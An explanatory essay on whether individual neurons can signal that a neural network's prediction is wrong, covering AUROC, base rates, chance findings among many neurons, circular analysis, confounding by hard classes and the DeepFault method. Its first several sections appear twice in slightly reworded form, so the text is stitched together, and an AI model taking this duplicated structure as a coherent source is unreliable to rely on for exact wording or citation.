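# Individual neurons as indicators of whether a network's prediction is correct

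## What a neuron would have to do to indicate reliability

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output by passing numbers through many simple units called neurons. After training, most of its outputs are right, but some are still wrong, and a wrong output often looks no different from a right one. Researchers have found neurons whose activity differs, on some dataset, between inputs a network gets wrong and those it gets right. These error-correlated neurons might serve as a reliability indicator, a signal of how likely a given prediction is to be correct that can be used without knowing the true answer.

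Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" and nobody knows the true label. One neuron in the middle of the network is unusually active, and on earlier photographs it was more active when the network was wrong. Whether the user should trust the label less depends on how the neuron behaved on photographs that weren't used to find it, and on whether the new photograph resembles them. It also depends on whether the network's own confidence already indicated the same risk of error, and on how someone chose the cutoff for "unusually active".

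### Neurons, layers and output confidence

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight set in training, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a layer of three neurons that receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The example uses the function ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is also 0.666. The second neuron has an activation of 1.574. The third has a sum of −3.018, so its activation is 0.

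A classifier is a network that picks one label from a fixed list. The toy layer becomes a classifier if we add a final layer that computes a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Suppose the cat score is the sum of the first two activations, 2.240, and the dog score is twice the first activation, 1.332. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probability of "cat" is 9.39 / (9.39 + 3.79), or about 0.71. The network answers "cat", and 0.71 is its output confidence. The user sees the label and perhaps the 0.71, but not the toy layer's three activations.

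Image classifiers are often convolutional, which makes the word "neuron" ambiguous. Each filter slides over the whole image and produces a map of numbers. Feucht and Bau note that researchers disagree about whether "neuron" means the filter or one position in its map. Treating the whole map, called a channel, as one neuron requires reducing it to one number, such as its average or maximum.

Output confidence is itself a reliability indicator. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed that wrong predictions tend to have lower softmax probabilities than right ones. But the probabilities are misleading if read as the chance that a prediction is correct. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their classifier's wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80%.

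A language model writes text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) rather than choosing from a short list of labels, but researchers can still grade it by asking questions with known answers. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) put 500 trivia questions to seven models. They counted an answer as right if it matched the reference answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles, and as wrong otherwise. Many of the wrong answers are hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported.

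This grading can count a correct answer as an error if its wording is unexpected, and a neuron that predicts odd wording will then seem to predict mistakes. A neuron in a language model has a separate activation at every token, so researchers must also choose where to read it. Roy and colleagues read it at five positions, the first after the model had processed the question but before it had produced a word. To measure output confidence, they combined the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer and corrected for its length.

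### Measuring how well a neuron separates errors

Using a neuron's activation as a warning requires a threshold. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes the general form, in which a function assigns each input *x* a score *g*(*x*), and the system outputs the prediction if *g*(*x*) is at least τ and withholds it otherwise. If a neuron is more active on errors, the system instead warns when the activation exceeds τ. Here, a lower τ catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

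The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual summary of performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct predictions falsely flagged as the threshold changes. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct prediction.

Suppose the neuron has activations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 on three errors, and 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on four correct predictions. That makes twelve pairs of one error and one correct prediction. The error at 0.9 ranks above all four correct predictions, the one at 0.7 ranks above three and the one at 0.3 ranks above two. The error has the higher activation in nine of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An activation threshold of 0.5 would catch two of the three errors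 and falsely flag one of the four correct predictions.

The value depends only on how the activations rank, so doubling every activation does not change it. A neuron that is more active on correct predictions gets a value below 0.5, but reversing its sign makes it as useful as a neuron equally far above 0.5. In a small sample, a single prediction can change the value substantially. Adding one error with an activation of 0.05 to the example would lower the value to 9 pairs out of 16, or 0.56.

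AUROC also ignores how common errors are, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, so a neuron with the same AUROC can give warnings that are worth heeding on one dataset but not on another. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations, reports that compact language models were wrong on 2.5% of the questions in one dataset and 93% in another. With a threshold that catches 80% of errors and falsely flags 20% of correct predictions, only about 9% of the warnings would concern real errors at the lower error rate, compared with about 98% at the higher rate.

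### Four requirements

To indicate reliability, a neuron must first separate errors from correct predictions on held-out data, meaning examples used neither to train the network nor to choose the neuron. A high AUROC on the data used to find the neuron is weak evidence, because in a large network a few neurons will separate any given batch of errors by chance.

The neuron must also keep indicating reliability under distribution shift, when inputs differ from those used to train the network or choose the neuron, which is when users most need a warning. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the kinds of shift with a classifier for apes and bears. It might be shown an ape of a breed missing from its training data, which still has a correct label, or a meerkat or a photograph of a house number, which has no correct label. The example also shows why unfamiliar inputs should not be confused with errors,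 as they often are. The classifier may label the unfamiliar ape correctly and an ordinary bear incorrectly, so a neuron that is active on unfamiliar inputs need not be active on errors. Jaeger and colleagues criticize much of the research on detecting unfamiliar data because researchers promise to catch a classifier's failures but never test whether their methods do.

A network's output already gives a confidence for every prediction, so the neuron must add something to it. If a neuron's activation simply rose as confidence fell, it could have an excellent AUROC and still be useless. One fair test takes predictions of equal confidence, say all those near 0.9, and checks whether the wrong ones still show higher activation. Another fits one error predictor on confidence alone and a second on confidence plus the neuron, then compares the two on held-out data. Confidence is a strong baseline,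 since plain softmax confidence performed best overall when Jaeger and colleagues compared many scoring methods. A neuron could help most with confident errors, which confidence alone doesn't flag. It might also give an earlier signal, because Roy and colleagues point out that output confidence exists only once a model has begun to answer, whereas a monitor can read activations before the first word.

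The last requirement gets less attention than it should, I suspect because AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold. A user has to choose one, but has no graded answers from the new setting to base it on.

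## What a neuron would have to do to indicate reliability

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through many simple units called neurons. After training, most of its outputs are right, but the wrong ones often look no different. Researchers have found neurons whose activity differs, on some dataset, between the inputs a network gets right and those it gets wrong. These error-correlated neurons might serve as a reliability indicator, a signal that can be used to estimate how likely a prediction is to be correct without knowing the true answer.

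Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" and nobody knows the true label. One neuron in the middle of the network is unusually active, and on earlier photographs it was more active when the network was wrong. Whether the user should trust the label less depends on how the neuron behaved on photographs that weren't used to find it, and on whether the new photograph resembles them. It also depends on whether the network's own confidence already indicated that the label might be wrong, and on how "unusually active" was defined.

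### Neurons, layers and output confidence

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight learned in training, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give the example of a layer of three neurons with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. They use the function ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so the activation is also 0.666. The second neuron has an activation of 1.574. The third has a sum of −3.018, so its activation is 0.

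A classifier is a network that picks one label from a fixed list. The toy layer becomes part of a classifier if we add a final layer that computes a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Suppose the cat score is the sum of the first two activations, 2.240, and the dog score is twice the first activation, 1.332. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their total. The probability of "cat" is then 9.39 / (9.39 + 3.79), or about 0.71. The network's prediction is "cat", and 0.71 is its output confidence. The user sees the label and perhaps the 0.71, but not the toy layer's three activations.

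Image classifiers are often convolutional, which makes the word "neuron" ambiguous. One filter slides over the whole image and produces a map of numbers instead of a single number. Feucht and Bau note that researchers disagree about whether "neuron" means the filter or one position in its map. Treating the filter's whole output, called a channel, as one neuron requires reducing the map to one number, such as its average or maximum.

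Output confidence is itself a long-standing indicator of reliability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that wrong predictions tend to have lower softmax probabilities than correct ones. But these probabilities are misleading if read as the chance of being correct. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, their classifier's wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80%.

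A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time rather than choosing from a short list of labels, but researchers can still grade it by asking questions with known answers. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions and compared each answer with the reference answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. They counted a match as right and anything else as wrong. Many studies call such wrong answers hallucinations, a term for fluent answers that are false or unsupported.

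This grading can count a correct answer in unexpected wording as an error, and a neuron that predicts odd wording will then look like a neuron that predicts mistakes. Researchers also have to choose where to read a neuron, because a neuron in a language model has a separate activation at every token. Roy and colleagues took readings at five positions, starting at the point where the model has processed the question but not yet produced a word. They measured output confidence by combining the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer and correcting for its length.

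### Measuring how well a neuron separates errors

Using a neuron's activation as a warning requires choosing a threshold. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form, in which a function assigns each input *x* a score *g*(*x*), and the system passes on the prediction if *g*(*x*) is at least τ and withholds it otherwise. If a neuron is more active on errors, the system instead warns when the activation exceeds τ. A lower τ then catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

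The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the usual summary of performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of errors caught at each threshold against the share of correct predictions falsely flagged. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct prediction.

Suppose a neuron has activations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 on three errors, and 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on four correct predictions. That makes twelve pairs of one error and one correct prediction. The error at 0.9 outranks all four correct predictions, the one at 0.7 outranks three and the one at 0.3 outranks two. The error has the higher activation in nine of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A threshold of 0.5 would catch two of the three errors and falsely flag one of the four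 correct predictions.

The value depends only on how the activations rank, so doubling every activation doesn't change it. A neuron that is more active on *correct* predictions gets a value below 0.5, and reversing its sign makes it just as useful. In a small sample, a single prediction can change the value a lot. One more error, with an activation of 0.05, would lower the example's value to 9 pairs out of 16, or 0.56.

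AUROC also does not account for how common errors are, a weakness that Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detection methods, reports that compact language models were wrong on 2.5% of the questions in one dataset and 93% in another. If a threshold caught 80% of errors and falsely flagged 20% of correct predictions, about 9% of its warnings would concern real errors at the lower error rate, and about 98% at the higher one.

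### Four requirements

To indicate reliability, a neuron has to separate errors from correct predictions on held-out data, meaning examples used neither to train the network nor to choose the neuron. A high AUROC on the data used to choose the neuron is weak evidence, because in a large network a few neurons will separate any given batch of errors from correct predictions by chance.

The neuron also has to keep indicating reliability under distribution shift, when inputs differ from those used to train the network or choose the neuron, because users most need a warning then. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the kinds of shift with a classifier for apes and bears. Some unfamiliar inputs still have a correct label, such as an ape of a breed missing from the training data, while others, such as a meerkat or a photograph of a house number, have none. A neuron that is active on unfamiliar inputs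 need not be active on errors, though the two are often confused. The classifier may label the unfamiliar ape correctly and get an ordinary bear wrong. Jaeger and colleagues criticize much of the research on detecting unfamiliar data for not testing whether its methods catch a classifier's failures, which is their stated purpose.

Every prediction already has an output confidence, so a useful neuron must add information to it. A neuron whose activation simply rose as confidence fell could have an excellent AUROC and still add nothing. One fair test is to take predictions of equal confidence, say all those near 0.9, and check whether the wrong ones still show higher activation. Another is to fit one error predictor on confidence alone and a second on confidence plus the neuron's activation, then compare the two on held-out data. Confidence is a strong baseline. When Jaeger and colleagues compared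 a range of scoring methods, plain softmax confidence performed best overall. A neuron could help most with confident errors, which confidence alone does not flag. It might also provide an earlier signal. Roy and colleagues point out that output confidence exists only once a model has begun to answer, whereas a monitor can read activations before the first word.

The remaining requirement is that someone can set the neuron's threshold without labels from the new setting, since a user who had the true answers would hardly need a warning. This is easy to overlook because AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but a user has to choose one. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) show in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* that a threshold chosen in one setting can fail in another. They set a threshold so that a language model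 would answer science questions with at most 10% errors and decline the rest. The error rate was 7.3% under the original prompt, but 20.3% under a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning. Setting a new threshold with labelled examples from the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered 36% of the questions instead of 67%.

A small number of labels can be enough for a new dataset, but Salem and colleagues could not certify any threshold with 25. Even if all 25 answers were right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%, which is over the limit. Their scores came mostly from output probabilities rather than neurons, but a neuron whose typical activation changes with the prompt would have the same problem.

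No one can meet this demand for every kind of shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that when inputs and labels may shift together in any way, unlabelled inputs are not enough to certify the thresholds its method needs. A threshold set without labels may be justified if someone has verified that the shift has a particular structure, for instance that only the mix of inputs has changed. In practice, then, we need to ask which assumption, or how many labels, a neuron's threshold requires.

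### Warning, diagnosis and changing behaviour

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review research into the internal workings of networks in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and list monitoring a system, modifying it and predicting its behaviour as separate goals. Work on error-correlated neurons often conflates such goals, but evidence that a neuron is useful for one does not show that it is useful for another.

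To warn that a particular prediction is wrong, a neuron's activity only needs to correlate dependably with errors, and the neuron may play no part in causing them. A neuron that is unreliable for this purpose can still help developers diagnose the network's faults across many inputs. For example, Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. If a neuron for hands were active on many images wrongly labeled "fish", a developer would learn about the shortcut, even if most photographs containing hands were labeled correctly.

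Correcting a network's errors takes more than predicting them from its activations, because changing the activations must also improve the answer. Roy and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of activations, to detect wrong answers. The probes beat chance in the larger models, but shifting the activations along the direction the probes had found corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models. The researchers intervened at only one layer and one position, so intervening elsewhere might correct some.

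Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a similar gap in medical triage. A probe on one model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's replies caught only 65 of 144 hazards. The most successful intervention on that model recovered 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Although the probe predicted hazards rather than the model's errors, the result also shows that reading information from a model's activations does not guarantee that it can be used to correct the model's answers.

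### Why single neurons attract researchers, and why they may disappoint

Reading a neuron takes almost no extra computation, since the network computes the activation anyway. A neuron may also have a meaning that people can check. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves at a particular angle, and concludes from thousands of hours of study that most neurons, or in some cases combinations of them, are understandable. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) reports single neurons in language models that respond to properties such as being Python code. If a neuron like that indicated that a prediction was unreliable, the user would know what in the input had activated it.

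Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. According to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, one study of a small language model found 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron on average. Polysemantic neurons are harder to use as reliability indicators. If a classifier makes its mistakes on cars, for example, the cat-and-car neuron will correlate with errors on a dataset full of cars but raise false alarms on a dataset full of cats.

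A neuron can also seem meaningful only because of how it was inspected. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the inputs that most strongly activated a random combination of neurons looked coherent about as often as those that most strongly activated a single neuron.

The information may also be spread across many neurons, with little in any one of them. For example, one neuron's activation might equal the brightness of the image plus an error signal, and another's might equal the brightness minus the same signal. If brightness varies between 1 and 10 and the error signal is 1 for errors and 0 otherwise, either neuron alone barely separates errors from correct predictions. Their difference, which is 2 for errors and 0 otherwise, separates them perfectly. A linear probe can find this difference, which a search through single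 neurons would miss.

One explanation for such mixing is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has neurons, so features must share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues point out that features can also be spread across several neurons even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in trained models. In the small artificial networks studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), neurons became more polysemantic as features became rarer in the data, but the same network could contain both polysemantic neurons and neurons with a single meaning. A neuron that responds only to errors is therefore possible in principle, but experiments are needed to tell whether a given network has one.

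## How the search is done and how chance and confounding mislead it

Researchers look for error-correlated neurons by running a trained network on inputs whose correct answers they know. The search usually goes like this:

1. Divide the inputs into a search set and a test set, and put the test set aside.
2. Run the network on the search set, and record its predictions and the activation of every neuron.
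3. Compare each prediction with the known answer and mark it right or wrong.
4. Score each neuron by how much its activation differs between wrong predictions and right ones.
5. Keep the neurons with the best scores, and fix any weights or thresholds.
6. Run the network on the test set and measure how well the chosen neurons separate errors from correct predictions there.

The search compares thousands of neurons, so one can score well in step 4 by luck. A neuron can also score well by responding to something that merely tends to occur in difficult inputs.

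### Scoring the neurons

The simplest score is the difference of means, which is the neuron's average activation on errors minus its average on correct predictions. For the three errors and four correct predictions in the earlier AUROC example, the difference is about 0.26. Doubling a neuron's activations doubles this score but leaves AUROC unchanged, so neurons with large activations will dominate a difference-of-means ranking unless researchers first put all neurons on the same scale. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* also lists mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It can detect a neuron that is either very active or almost inactive on errors and moderately active on correct predictions, which AUROC might score near 0.5. DeepFault, a method for finding faulty neurons, instead uses "suspiciousness" formulas based on how often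 a neuron is active during errors.

A linear probe with an L1 penalty scores all the neurons together. Training looks for the weights *w* that minimize

−Σ log P(actual outcome | activations) + λ Σ |*w*ⱼ|.

The first sum runs over the inputs and is small when the probe assigned high probabilities to the actual outcomes. The second runs over the neurons and adds a penalty for every nonzero weight. As *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) explains, this penalty shrinks the less important weights to zero, and researchers rank the neurons by the weights that remain. A larger λ generally leaves fewer neurons.

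The choice of score can change which neurons the search finds. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) used AUROC and an L1 probe to search for neurons that distinguish AI-written text from human writing, and the two methods selected largely different neurons. The AUROC search kept neurons that scored above 0.7 or below 0.3 and passed a significance test. For text from four of the AI systems, it kept between 238 and 784 neurons, while the L1 probe kept between 58 and 74.

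Redundancy probably explains the difference in numbers. If twenty neurons carry the same signal, all twenty have a high AUROC, but an L1 probe gains little from using more than one or two of them. Which ones it keeps can be arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the neurons its probes selected were strongly correlated with neurons the probes had left out. Redundancy doesn't explain why so many of an L1 probe's neurons would be missing from the larger AUROC set. They may be missing because a probe can also use neurons that are weak alone but informative in combination, like the pair of brightness neurons described earlier.

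In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an L1 probe to search for neurons that predict hallucinations. They labelled language models' answers to trivia questions, recorded how much each neuron contributed while the model produced the answer, and kept the neurons with positive weights. They then tested the probe on other datasets and compared it with probes trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. This useful control shows how much the selection itself contributes.

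### Luck among thousands of neurons

Suppose a search covers 10,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, and the network gets 50 of the inputs wrong. Suppose also that every activation is pure noise. Each neuron's true AUROC is then 0.5, but its measured AUROC will be somewhat higher or lower by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance difference, is

SE = √((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)),

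where *m* is the number of errors and *n* the number of correct predictions. With *m* = 50 and *n* = 950, this is √(1,001 / 570,000), or about 0.042.

If researchers had picked one neuron in advance, an AUROC above 0.6 would be surprising, since noise produces one less than 1% of the time. Among 10,000 neurons, however, about 85 will exceed 0.6. The largest of 10,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.85 standard errors above the mean, so the expected AUROC of the best neuron is

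0.5 + 3.85 × 0.042 ≈ 0.66.

The neuron was more active on the errors among these 1,000 inputs, but on 1,000 new inputs with the same number of errors, its expected AUROC is again 0.5. The measured value will fall between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of such tests.

The number of errors affects the best AUROC expected by chance much more than the number of neurons does. Gemma 3 4B, a small language model that Cavus and colleagues searched, has 348,160 neurons of the kind they examined. With that many independent noise neurons, the expected best AUROC would rise only from 0.66 to 0.69. Adding 9,000 correct predictions to the original example would leave the expected best at about 0.66, but having 500 errors among 10,000 inputs would lower it to 0.55. Accurate networks are therefore difficult to search, because collecting enough errors may take a very large number of labelled inputs.

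Real neurons are correlated, so 10,000 of them provide fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a high AUROC by luck. If they formed 100 groups of 100 identical neurons, the expected best AUROC by chance would be about 0.61. But all 100 neurons in the best group would top the ranking together, which would look like strong confirmation even though they reflected a single chance result.

One safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-positive rate by the number of neurons tested. In the example, keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% means accepting only neurons with a *p*-value (the probability of so extreme a result under pure noise) below 0.000005, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69. The correction is stricter than necessary when neurons are correlated, and it misses many real effects. A neuron with a true AUROC of 0.6 would pass only about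 one time in fifty, and its measured AUROC would then be at least 0.69, which overstates its usefulness.

Another safeguard is to shuffle the labels, which Meyers and Kreiman recommend in *Tutorial on Pattern Classification in Cell Recording* for studies that read information from the activity of brain cells. In a search for error-correlated neurons, researchers would randomly reassign the "right" and "wrong" marks, repeat the whole search and record the best AUROC it finds. Doing this many times shows the range of best AUROCs to expect when activations are unrelated to errors. Because the activations stay the same, the test also accounts for correlations between neurons.

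*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula that turns such comparisons into a *p*-value:

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real result) / (1 + number of shuffles).

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.0099.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Neuroscientists have had the same problem with brain scans, which measure activity in tens of thousands of small blocks called voxels. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) use the terms "circular analysis" and "double dipping" for selecting voxels or neurons and then measuring an effect in them with the same data.

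They demonstrated the problem with brain scans of people judging pictures of objects. In one task, people judged whether the object was animate, and in another, whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels that responded differently between conditions, and only then split the data to train and test a classifier. The classifier seemed to identify both the task and the category of object with over 90% accuracy, but the same analysis of random numbers gave equivalent results. When they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the category, which was still significant.

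The same mistake is easy to make with artificial neurons, because the flawed analysis did include a separate test set. If researchers choose neurons using the whole dataset, then train a probe on one half and test it on the other, the test half has already influenced the result.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them. They didn't conclude that all of these papers' main claims were wrong, because the distortion may often have been small. In one simulation, they selected voxels with a proper correction for multiple tests and found a region that really was active. But when they reused the same data to compare two conditions with identical effects, they found a significant difference in 20 of 100 runs, when a sound test would have found one in about 5. A neuron that passes a strict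 correction during the search therefore still needs its AUROC measured on fresh data.

When a network makes few errors, setting some aside for testing leaves even fewer for the search. Cross-validation reduces this problem by dividing the data into, say, five parts, searching on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has served once as the test set. Meyers and Kreiman stress that neurons must be selected anew in each round, using only that round's training data. Each round may select different neurons, so the average result describes how well the search procedure works. Anyone who wants to rely on one particular neuron still needs to test it on new data.

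Other choices can let test data into the search. For example, researchers may try several layers or token positions and report whichever worked best. Gao and colleagues chose the strength of their L1 penalty partly by the probe's accuracy on a held-out set, which made that set part of the search. Their tests on datasets they hadn't used for the search are better evidence than the probe's accuracy on that set.

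Testing on fresh data guards against neurons that predict correctness only by chance, but it can't show that a signal comes from anything the network has learned. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found voxels that seemed to predict the emotions involved, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of voxels. The 2025 paper describes a similar result for BERT, a language model, after its trained weights were replaced with random ones. Some components of its activations correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations, but a probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment in held-out sentences better than chance.

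The paper then compared trained BERT with 100 randomized versions. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, yet no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomized networks, probably because even random layers pass on some information about which words a sentence contains. Researchers could use the same control when they search for error-correlated neurons. If neurons in a randomized copy predict the original network's mistakes equally well, the signal probably comes from the inputs, some of which are harder than others.

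### Hard classes and hard questions

A confounder is something related to both a neuron's activity and the network's errors, which can make the neuron appear to track errors when it doesn't. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten equally common classes. It misclassifies 30% of one class and 2% of each of the others. One neuron's activation exceeds a threshold on every photograph from the hard class and on no others.

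Out of 1,000 photographs, 100 come from the hard class, and the network gets 30 of them wrong. It also gets 18 of the other 900 wrong, which makes 48 errors and 952 correct predictions. The neuron fires on 30 of the 48 errors (62.5%) but only 70 of the 952 correct predictions (7.4%). Its AUROC is about 0.78 and would stay near that value however much fresh data it was tested on, as long as the mix of classes was the same.

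Yet the neuron can't separate errors from correct predictions within any class, since it fires on all 100 photographs in the hard class and on none in the others. The overall AUROC doesn't reflect this because only about 8% of the pairs used to compute it consist of an error and a correct prediction from the same class. The AUROC for those pairs alone is 0.5.

The remedy is to test within classes, but the result can depend on whether photographs are grouped by true class or predicted class. Suppose the hard class is "wolf", and the network labels 30% of wolves as huskies. A neuron that fires on every wolf and nothing else can't distinguish the mislabelled wolves from the rest. But among photographs labelled "husky", it fires only on the mislabelled wolves, so comparing the neuron with the label would reveal all of those errors. Testing within the true class shows whether a neuron tracks anything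 beyond a difficult class, but testing within the predicted class is closer to the user's situation, because the user sees only the label.

Some photographs within a class are still harder than others. Researchers can remove part of this difference by comparing predictions with the same label and similar confidence, but this leaves few errors in each comparison. Even before matching on confidence, the example has 30 errors in the hard class, giving a standard error of 0.063, and only two in each of the others. Researchers can also adapt the shuffling test by reassigning the "right" and "wrong" marks only within each class. The hard class then keeps its 30% error rate in every shuffle, so a neuron that only detects the class scores the same on shuffled marks as on real ones.

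In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) found this kind of confounding in research on language models. They gave questions to a small text model and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether a much larger model, LLaMA-3-8B, would answer correctly. Without access to LLaMA's activations, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on ParaRel, a dataset of factual questions, compared with 0.89 for a probe on those activations. The questions alone were therefore enough to achieve most of the probe's apparent success.

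One reason was that LLaMA's accuracy varied widely between subject areas. When the researchers split the data so that the training and test questions came from different areas, the outside classifier's AUROC fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. The remaining gap suggests that LLaMA's activations contain some information about its errors that the outside classifier can't get from the question. The probe read many activations at once, but a single neuron that responded to a difficult subject would have the same weakness.

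Controlling for known confounders may not be enough. On Mintaka, another question set, Seo and colleagues controlled for subject area and for question type, because two-choice questions are easier to guess than open ones. The outside classifier still had an AUROC of 0.62.

Gao and colleagues' search set may have a similar problem. They sampled ten answers to each question, then kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. This removes answers that were right or wrong by luck, but it also means that the correct and incorrect answers come from different questions. The questions the model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure subjects, so the search could pick out a neuron that responds to unfamiliar names. Such a neuron might give useful warnings, but it wouldn't catch a wrong answer about a familiar subject. A more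 demanding test would compare right and wrong answers to the *same* question, but the filter removed the questions that had both.

### How often a warning is right

A search set with equal numbers of errors and correct predictions also makes warnings look more dependable than they would be in most applications. Let *p* be the share of predictions that are wrong, *h* the share of errors on which a neuron fires and *f* the share of correct predictions on which it fires. When the neuron fires, the probability that the prediction is wrong is

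*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The table shows what happens in 1,000 predictions at different error rates if a neuron fires on 80% of errors and 10% of correct predictions.

| Error rate | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

In every row, the neuron's firing multiplies the odds of an error by eight, but when the error rate is 1%, those odds start at only 1 to 99.

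Users who know the error rate in a new setting can put it into the formula, but the result will be right only if *h* and *f* have stayed the same. They would stay the same if errors became more common without any change in what the errors or the correct predictions were like. They often change when the mix of inputs changes.

The neuron that detects the hard class shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose this class grows from 10% to 50% of the photographs and the error rate within each class stays the same. Out of 1,000 photographs, the network now misclassifies 150 of the 500 in the hard class and 10 of the other 500, so its overall error rate is 16%. The neuron fires on 94% of errors, up from 62.5%, and on 42% of correct predictions, up from 7.4%.

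Only 30% of the warnings are right, because the neuron still fires on exactly the photographs in the hard class, and the network still gets 30% of those wrong. Combining the new error rate with the old firing rates would wrongly give about 62%. The AUROC falls only from 0.78 to 0.76, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem.

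## DeepFault: scoring neurons by how often they are active during errors

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) was an early attempt to find neurons whose activity correlates with errors. It applied a software-testing method for finding faulty lines of code to the neurons of small image classifiers. Neurons score high if they are often active when the network is wrong and rarely active when it is right. The scores were meant to help find badly trained neurons and generate difficult test images, not to warn users about particular predictions, which limits what we can learn about reliability from the results.

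### Lines of code and neurons

Spectrum-based fault localization, the method DeepFault borrows, starts with a program that passes some of its tests and fails others. A tool records which lines each test runs, and this record is called the program's spectrum. Suppose a checkout program fails 4 tests and passes 20. A line that handles discounts runs in all 4 failed tests and in 1 of the passed ones, while a line that adds up the basket runs in all 24. A programmer would inspect the discount line first. *A Study on Different Spectra in Fault Localization* cites a 2018 survey in which 41% of fault-localization studies used spectrum-based fault localization.

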